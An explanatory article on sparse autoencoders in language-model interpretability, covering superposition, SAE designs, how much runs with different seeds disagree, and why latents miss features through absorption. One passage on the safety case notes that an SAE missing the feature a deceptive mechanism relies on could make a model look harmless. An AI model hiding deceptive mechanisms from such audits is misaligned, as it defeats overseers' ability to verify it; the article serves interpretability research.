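# Why one sparse autoencoder finds only part of a language model's features, and whether wider or combined autoencoders find more

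## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what counts as a missed feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept that a person can name, such as French text or a percent sign. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes and how. In practice, one SAE finds only part of what a model represents. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different lists, and some directions stay inactive on text where their concept is plainly present. Researchers have tried to fix this by making the list longer or by combining several SAEs into one.

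### Features as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, an early model that many sparse autoencoder (SAE) studies use, each activation has 768 numbers. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, although researchers first hoped that each neuron would track one concept.

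SAEs rest on a different assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write this as

$$a(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

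where $a(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is how strongly the concept is present. A feature, in this sense, is a property of the input that the model itself represents. The definition is harder to pin down than it looks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observe that "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture, yet they found no fully satisfactory rule for telling the two apart.

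A model can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A model that uses them can store many more features, but with interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others look slightly present too. Interference matters little if features are rare, because two rare features almost never appear together. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, whom a language model may represent even though they appear in fewer than one in a million tokens.

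Three directions in a plane make the smallest useful example. Place them 120 degrees apart, each of length one:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, a reading along $w_1$ gives −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference. The interference is negative here, so setting negative readings to zero removes it.

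Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks whose features they had chosen. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, but it fits the behaviour of neurons well.

### From activation to latents and back

An SAE tries to undo superposition. Its encoder turns the activation $a$ into a longer vector $c$ that is mostly zeros, and its decoder adds up directions to rebuild $a$:

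$$c = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i f_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the $m$ units is a latent. The number $c_i$ is how strongly latent $i$ fires, and $f_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call the latents "features". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) instead uses "latent" for a unit of the SAE and "feature" for the concept that the unit may represent. The distinction matters whenever latents and features don't correspond.

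Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small over millions of activations. In the basic design the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|c\|_1$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the latents and so favours solutions in which few of them fire. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. The loss does not measure whether latents correspond to concepts, and training uses no labels. The latents will therefore match the model's features only to the extent that the sparse description of the activations with the lowest loss is also the model's own.

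SAE designs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ and in how they enforce sparsity.

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty for sparsity, which also shrinks the latents that do fire.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty.
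- A JumpReLU SAE, the design that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes whatever falls below it, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

Suppose a ReLU SAE has learned the three directions in the plane example perfectly. It has three latents, its encoder and decoder both use $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, its biases are zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Let feature 1 be present at strength 2, so the activation is (2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which matches the activation exactly. The loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, all from the penalty.

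If we now add feature 2 at strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only the first latent fires. The decoder returns (1.5, 0), the squared error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.9. The SAE has exactly the right direction for feature 2, but that feature's latent stays at zero because feature 1's contribution to the dot product cancels feature 2's. Shi and colleagues point out a worse case, in which all three features are present at equal strength. The directions then sum to zero, and no method could distinguish that activation from one with no features. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so collisions this severe should be much rarer.

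### Width, L0 and explained variance

The width of an SAE is its number of latents, $m$, and its dictionary is the full set of decoder directions. L0 is the average number of latents active per activation, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. In the example, the width is 3 and the L0 over the two activations is 1. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with widths of up to 16 million.

A sparse autoencoder's width, meaning its number of latents, can overstate how many features it finds, because some latents stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of latents die without countermeasures. When they took countermeasures, 7 percent died in their largest autoencoder.

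Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds its input. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, defines it as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always returning the average activation. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) compute it separately for each coordinate and then average, so figures from different papers are not always exactly comparable. They chose base SAEs with an explained variance as close as possible to 90 percent, which suggests what level researchers consider usable. For a given width and training method, lowering L0 usually reduces explained variance.

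### Why a complete list would matter

A partial dictionary is enough for many purposes. Detecting one concept, or steering a model's output in one direction, requires only one good latent. Completeness matters for more ambitious goals.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's goals, Olah (2023) writes that safety researchers would like to be able to claim that "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot support such a claim, because it measures average behaviour on the inputs tried. A complete set of features might help, since researchers could check that no harmful mechanism uses any of them, though Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. Elhage and colleagues had made the same argument a year earlier, and thought that listing every feature could also reveal problems nobody was looking for.

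This kind of check covers only the features on the list. If an SAE misses the feature that a deceptive mechanism depends on, every latent in the dictionary can look harmless and the conclusion can still be wrong.

The plan also assumes that there is one correct list to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) says that the units in such a list would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller ones. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces the plan of listing every feature to a strong version of the idea that models are made of features, and argues that this version is probably untrue. If that is right, some apparent misses are not failures of the SAE, because there was no single feature to find.

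### Four ways to miss a feature

The simplest kind of missed feature is one that no latent represents. The SAE then leaves part of the activation out of its reconstruction, which raises the reconstruction error. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a large SAE had latents for particular chemical elements and a smaller one had none.

A latent can also fire on most examples of its concept but not all. One cause is interference, as in the worked example. Another is absorption, in which a latent for "starts with S" stays at zero on the word "short" because a more specific latent represents the first letter instead. These misses are hard to notice because the examples on which the latent does fire all look right.

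An SAE can combine several features in one latent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. With six latents, one for each colour and each shape, an SAE needs two active latents to describe a coloured shape, but with nine latents, one for each combination, it needs only one. Because the sparsity penalty favours fewer active latents, an SAE with enough latents may learn "blue square" and have no latent for "blue", even though its reconstruction can be perfect.

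Finally, an SAE may cover a region of activation space well but learn different directions in each training run. Two perpendicular axes can describe every point in a plane however they are rotated. If no rotation fits the data better than the others, the SAE's random starting weights determine which one it learns. Paulo and Belrose found latents that depended on the random seed in SAEs trained on several language models. In such cases the SAE still captures the information, but a single latent from one run is not a safe basis for a claim about the model.

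These failures need different remedies. More latents could capture a missing feature, but the colour and shape example suggests that they could also make fusing more likely. Combining runs adds directions that any single run lacks, but it wouldn't obviously fix a latent that is inactive on the same words in every run.

### Judging an SAE without the true features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that, as a result, researchers can compute the true quality of an SAE only on synthetic models, whose features they built in themselves. For real models, they use proxy measures of quality.

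- Agreement between runs shows that a latent does not depend on the random seed. It does not show that the latent is right, since every run could make the same mistake.
- Labelled concepts show whether the SAE has a latent for something a person thought to test. Gao and colleagues put together 61 yes-or-no tasks and, for each, looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. They note that the method leans on strong assumptions about which features are natural.
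- Synthetic data shows directly how many known features an SAE recovers, but only for data made that way. The main model in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 known directions, some of them arranged in hierarchies to resemble language.
- Reconstruction error shows how much of the activation the SAE fails to return, and not which features went with it.

A low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could store a direction for every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly without revealing any structure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in a more realistic setting, using 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions. Three SAE designs, including JumpReLU, reached an explained variance of 0.67 to 0.73 but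 recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common, so recovery depends on the SAE's design as well as the data.

Most of these comparisons need a rule for when two directions count as the same. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two latents usually count as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 46 degrees or less. In 768 dimensions, two random directions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so they almost never reach 0.7 by chance, although the same threshold would be loose in a plane.

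Paulo and Belrose apply the rule strictly. They use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing, to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings agree and both similarities reach 0.7. Otherwise, the latent is unpaired. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour, without requiring one-to-one pairs, gave almost the same share of matches. The similarities fell into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated pairs.

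Leask and colleagues also arrived at a threshold of 0.7, by adding latents from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, which suggests that they carried new information. Latents above the threshold tended to duplicate what was already there. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2, they chose 0.4. The threshold is a working convention, and two directions with a similarity of exactly 0.7 match only partially, since each accounts for about half of the other's squared length.

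## How much do autoencoders trained on the same activations disagree?

The cleanest way to measure disagreement is to change only the random seed. Paulo and Belrose did this with two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, trained on activations from the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Both SAEs used the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order, but only 42 percent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported a share of about 53 percent.

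Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia with new seeds, for a total of nine. About 35 percent of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share falls slowly as the number of runs grows. A curve that levels off above zero fits the decline significantly better than one that keeps falling towards zero, although nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

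Many of the unpaired latents look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B write a short explanation of each latent, then use it to guess which passages would make the latent fire. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the average latent scored 0.72. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in a single run also scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single run probably misses some interpretable features.

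### Distinct latents and distinct features

If two dictionaries of width $m$ share a fraction $s$ of their latents, together they hold $(2-s)\,m$ distinct latents, and each holds a fraction

$$\frac{m}{(2-s)\,m} = \frac{1}{2-s}$$

of the total. For the Pythia SAEs, 42 percent of 32,768 is about 13,760 shared pairs. Two dictionaries have 65,536 latents in all, so about 51,800 are distinct, and one dictionary holds 63 percent of them. With the 30 percent overlap on Llama, one dictionary holds 59 percent.

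The nine runs give a much lower figure. If 35 percent of each dictionary is unique to its run, the nine runs have about 103,200 unique latents between them. The other 65 percent of each dictionary is about 21,300 latents, so even if all nine runs share the same ones, the total is at least 124,500. One run therefore has at most about 26 percent of the total.

These percentages don't measure the share of the model's features that one SAE finds, and 63 percent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on that share. In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose wrote that if each latent corresponds to a learned feature, close to 60 percent of learned features could depend on the seed. The version published at ICLR 2026 doesn't include that sentence. The condition may well be false, because two unpaired latents can be different mixtures of the same features. Counting distinct latents would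 then overcount the features. All the runs can also miss the same feature, and comparing them won't reveal it.

Low agreement between SAEs can occur both when each has found nearly all the features and when each has missed most of them. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, showed this using artificial activations built from known directions. They compared sets of directions by pairing them one to one and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. When they trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents on activations built from 80 directions, the average similarity was 0.95 between an SAE and the true directions, but only 0.77 between two runs. Each run had found nearly all the features, and the disagreement came from spare latents, which had no features left to represent. When they instead used 80 latents for 800 true directions, each run missed most of the features, and the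 average similarity was 0.75 to the true directions and 0.60 between runs.

### How often a latent comes back

A comparison of two runs gives only a yes or no for each latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated a probability instead. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents of which 64 could fire at once, on layer 7 of GPT-2. Their activations came from the residual stream, the running total that every layer of the model reads and adds to. As in the Pythia experiment, only the starting weights differed. For each latent $i$ in one run, they counted the other 95 runs that contained a similar decoder direction:

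$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(f_i,\, f_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The average of $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75. About 52 percent of latents were stable (they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs), and 10 percent were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5 percent). The remaining 38 percent fell in between.

Gerasimov and colleagues next tested how much stable and unstable latents matter. They set some latents to zero, measured how much less variance the reconstruction explained, and then put that reconstruction back into GPT-2 to see how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable latents fire on 0.18 percent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 percent, so the researchers masked four unstable latents for every stable one. Masking the unstable latents still changed both measures only slightly, while masking the stable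 ones did much more damage. Rarity alone does not explain this result, because the four-to-one ratio more than makes up for the difference in frequency. But the test averages over random groups of latents and ordinary text, so it would miss a single unstable latent that matters a great deal on a few unusual inputs.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Automatic explanations of unstable latents mostly describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro" or contain "cran". Explanations of stable latents more often describe words with a particular role in a sentence, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of explanations for unstable latents and 11 percent for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4 percent for unstable latents and 32 percent for stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable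 from their explanations alone with 88 percent accuracy on 100 examples.

Firing rarely probably makes a latent less likely to recur in another training run. In SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their counterparts in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern: the most frequent latents tended to appear in all nine runs and the rarest in only one, but a significant number of latents with no counterpart fired more often than the average shared latent.

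As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing from text. The share of stable latents collapsed, and most latents were unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds. Since the SAE design and the text were the same, this suggests that stability reflects something the trained model has learned. Automatic explanations distinguished the two models less reliably, because latents from the random model could also score highly. Heap and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high average scores don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model computes with. This weakens the argument from interpretable unpaired latents. A good explanation for the Supreme Court latent shows that it follows a pattern in the text, but not that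 the model treats that pattern as a unit.

### Why one study finds 35 percent and the other 10

The two studies seem to conflict, since Paulo and Belrose found 35 percent of latents in only one of nine runs, while Gerasimov and colleagues classed 10 percent as unstable. Differences in model and width explain little of this gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia-160M, and 8 to 11 percent of latents were unstable and 53 to 57 percent stable at the three layers they tested.

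The number of runs also explains little. A latent with reappearance probability $p$ is absent from all eight other runs with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is 17 percent even when $p$ is only 0.2. If the latents between the two extremes in the middle one of those Pythia layers had probabilities spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95, about 9 to 12 percent of all latents would appear in only one of nine runs.

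The remaining differences are the site and the matching rule. One study used MLP outputs and the other the residual stream, but the site does not have a consistent effect. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for MLP outputs than for the residual stream on GPT-2, but not on Pythia. The matching rule looks more important. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose require the encoder vectors to match as well. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both kinds of rule to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48 percent of latents had a close counterpart by decoder direction alone, but only 2 percent did when the encoder vectors also had to match. The gap may not be as large on language models, but the encoder requirement is the most likely reason the two studies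 differ.

The better rule depends on the use. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that dictionaries can look fairly stable across runs while the patterns of active latents differ. A researcher who wants to detect a concept needs latents that fire on the same text in every run, so decoder-only figures may overstate agreement for that purpose.

### What makes runs agree more

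Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders overlap less as their dictionaries get wider. Gerasimov and colleagues found mixed results. As width increased from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22 to 9 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

An experiment by Jedryszek and Crook supports a link between dictionary size and agreement. They added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, and the share of live latents that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. In the setting where they counted live latents, the penalty also cut their number from 16,384 to 1,699, and they suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. But the smaller dictionary can't explain all of it, because the number of shared latents also rose, from under about 330 (2 percent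 of 16,384) to about 600 (35 percent of 1,699).

Both main studies found that runs agree less when more latents can fire at once. Longer training increases agreement, up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8 percent, while the stable share kept growing slowly. Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence, because absorption gets worse with fewer active latents and longer training, the same conditions in which runs agree best.

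With more training data, reconstruction levels off much sooner than agreement between SAEs does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, strict matches to the reference rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 17 percent at 25 million and 29 percent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already very close to the reference by 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the individual latents have stabilized.

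The SAE's design matters as well. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
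| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of $k$ at once. The ReLU SAE has almost no unstable latents but reconstructs activations less accurately at similar sparsity. Better reconstruction doesn't always require more unstable latents, however. JumpReLU matches the densest TopK SAE's explained variance of 0.902 with a third as many unstable latents, though it uses 13 more active latents per token.

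Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a reason why an L1 penalty makes SAEs trained with different seeds agree more. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct the activation (1, 0). One latent that points along (1, 0) and fires at strength 1 does this exactly. So do two latents that point along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and each fire at about 0.83, because their second coordinates cancel. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so if it allows at least two latents to fire, both solutions have zero loss. Other pairs of angles also work, and the seed determines which solution the SAE reaches. An L1 penalty favors the single latent, because its strength is 1 while the pair's strengths add up to 1.67. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run rose from 6 to 95 percent,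 with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

Song and colleagues report the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M, where their TopK SAEs reached an average matched similarity of about 0.80, higher than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reviews this conflict and mentions dead latents as a possible cause. Dead latents are unlikely to have a match, so averaging over the whole dictionary lowers the score of any design with many of them. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds learned similar directions, but only about 26,000 of the 46,080 latents in the main example were still alive. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many latents that rarely fired, which pulled its average down. Among latents that fire regularly,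 most of the evidence favours the L1 penalty.

Measuring how much SAEs disagree requires training runs with different starting points. Earlier experiments had found archetypal SAEs, whose directions must be weighted averages of cluster centres in the data, to be unusually stable. But Brzozowski and Chung found that every run in those experiments had begun with the same cluster centres, and so with identical decoders. When they used random starting points, archetypal SAEs differed more from each other than ordinary TopK SAEs did, with an average distance to the nearest counterpart of about 0.35, against 0.17 for TopK. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in the widely used Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between them may partly result from that shared start.

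### Different directions in the same region

An unstable latent has no close counterpart in other runs, but the unstable latents of one run may still cover the same part of activation space as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by treating each run's unstable decoder directions as the columns of a matrix $X$. They first measured the matrix's effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which its columns spread:

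$$\mathrm{ER}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Here the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of $X$, which measure how far its columns extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. If the columns extend equally along $n$ axes, the effective rank is $n$. For equal numbers of latents, the effective rank was 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for the unstable latents and about 80 percent for the stable ones.

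They then took the main $r$ axes of the unstable latents in run $a$ and asked how much of the unstable latents in another run $s$ lies along them. With $P_a$ as the projection onto those axes, the share is

$$\frac{\|P_a X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}$$

where the subscript $F$ means that the squares of all the entries are summed. The axes from one run captured the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as each run's own axes did. A simple classifier pointed the same way. Trained to recognise unstable latents by their direction in one run, it worked about as well on another.

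The region is smaller than the full 768-dimensional space, but 60 percent of 768 is still about 460 dimensions, which leaves room for a great many features. The unstable latents lie in a common part of the space, but the result does not show that a few underlying quantities explain them.

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions to test whether a shared region could cause instability. Twenty of the directions lay in a single plane, and the other 80 were not confined to it. Each activation was the sum of eight of the 100 directions. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 directions almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the subspaces those latents spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

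The experiment shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to produce unstable latents in a shared region. Gerasimov and colleagues note that it doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. Some latents in the toy experiment probably also mixed directions in the plane with others outside it. If each SAE had spaced four latents evenly around the plane, every direction in the plane would have been within 45 degrees of one of them, which is close enough to count as a match. The reappearance rate was only a quarter.

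In language models, a few tokens have extremely large activations, so a single direction can account for 70 to 99.9 percent of all variation in a middle layer. Delisle and Tan found that TopK SAEs trained on real models often rebuild this direction from several latents whose other components cancel, as in the two-latent example. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 such latents, about 1 percent of those alive, and they almost never matched between runs. In the five most affected models, 44 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random.

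This effect is confined to the top of the ranking, so it need not contradict the masking tests, in which unstable latents hardly mattered. Over whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility. A random group of unstable latents can matter little on average even if a few of them matter a lot. But researchers often choose latents to study from the top of such rankings.

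When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 latents that reappeared rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models. Every run had reconstructed that direction almost exactly, so the disagreement did not arise because some runs had missed it. But the share for whole dictionaries stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so most of the disagreement has another source.

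### Missed features or another basis?

On the evidence so far, many unstable latents are better explained by runs picking different axes for the same region than by runs finding different samples of the model's features. These latents occupy the same region in every run and contribute little to reconstruction. The number of distinct latents also keeps growing at a rate that shows no sign of reaching zero, whereas runs that sampled different features should eventually leave few to find. If runs are only picking different axes, further runs add directions but little new information. A concept that varies continuously along a curve or surface would have the same effect, since any number of directions could approximate it.

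The first account still has support. If a model had far more features than the SAE has latents, further SAEs would also keep finding new ones, and rare features would be left out most often. In Song and colleagues' experiment with 800 features and 80 latents, disagreement did reflect missing features. Unstable directions also don't look like mere noise. Gerasimov and colleagues started one SAE with only reproducible latents, pooled from many runs. After brief further training, some of these latents had shifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that such directions help reconstruction.

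The two accounts are also compatible. In the rank-2 experiment, the plane contained 20 features, and the SAEs covered the plane without finding most of them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these features by taking activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracting what the other latents explained, and sorting the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's latents were, so the data contained information about individual features that the TopK SAEs had not used. However, the method depended on knowing how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a language model. Retraining the encoder around the recovered directions also did not improve explained variance.

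## Why does a latent stay silent on some examples of its own concept?

Gaps in a single latent's coverage are harder to notice than disagreement between two SAEs, which a second training run is enough to show. Researchers have studied absorption in more detail than interference, the other cause introduced earlier. Absorption lowers the training loss and is a variant of a milder effect called feature splitting.

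### One latent becomes several

In feature splitting, several specific latents in a wide SAE replace one general latent of a narrower SAE. For example, latents for algebra and geometry might replace a latent for mathematics. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple case in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an uppercase "L", so it takes both to cover all the words that start with L.

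To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained one classifier on the best latent for a letter, another on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by its F1, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). They count a split whenever an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. For "L", a second latent added about 0.08, which counts as a split, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For "N", no extra latent added as much as 0.01, so one latent was enough.

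A split like this can be harmless. Both "L" latents are easy to find and to describe in a few words, and a researcher who wants the general concept can check whether either one fires. For some purposes, separate latents are more useful than a single general one.

The drawback is that the dictionary no longer has a latent for the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an SAE with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. If the language model has a feature for punctuation marks in general, the SAE represents it only as a component of each specific latent's direction.

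### How a gap lowers the loss

In absorption, unlike in splitting, the general latent remains, but it fails to fire on some examples of its concept, and these exceptions follow no rule a person would guess. For instance, the S latent does not fire on "short".

Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to hierarchies, in which a child feature occurs only where its parent does. Suppose the parent is present on 25 percent of inputs and the child on 5 percent. Their directions $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation is then $p$ on 20 percent of inputs, $p + c$ on 5 percent, and zero on the other 75 percent.

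A faithful SAE has one latent for $p$ and one for $c$. An absorbing SAE differs in two ways:

- The encoder vector of the parent's latent is $p - c$ instead of $p$. When the parent is present alone, the dot product is still 1. When both features are present, it is 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent doesn't fire.
- The decoder direction of the child's latent is $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the two features. The latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which returns $p + c$ exactly.

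| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful SAE (parent latent, child latent) | Absorbing SAE (parent latent, child latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average L0 | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly, so their reconstruction errors are equal. The absorbing SAE is sparser by either measure, so it has the lower loss, even though the faithful SAE describes how the data arose. The absorbing SAE's parent latent fires on 80 percent of the parent's examples and on nothing else.

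Training can reach this solution in small steps. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with $p - \delta c$ as the parent's encoder vector and a child decoder direction proportional to $c + \delta p$. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, and the average L1 is

$$L_1(\delta) = 0.20 + 0.05\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right)$$

which falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.27. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the decoder directions, and their L1 falls further, to 0.25. In both versions the slope at the start is −0.05, which is minus the share of inputs that contain the child. The pressure to absorb is therefore strongest for common children.

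SAEs learn this solution in practice. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four perpendicular directions, using the frequencies above. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When a child feature occurred only if its parent did, the SAE absorbed the parent's direction into the child's latent, and the two unrelated features were unaffected.

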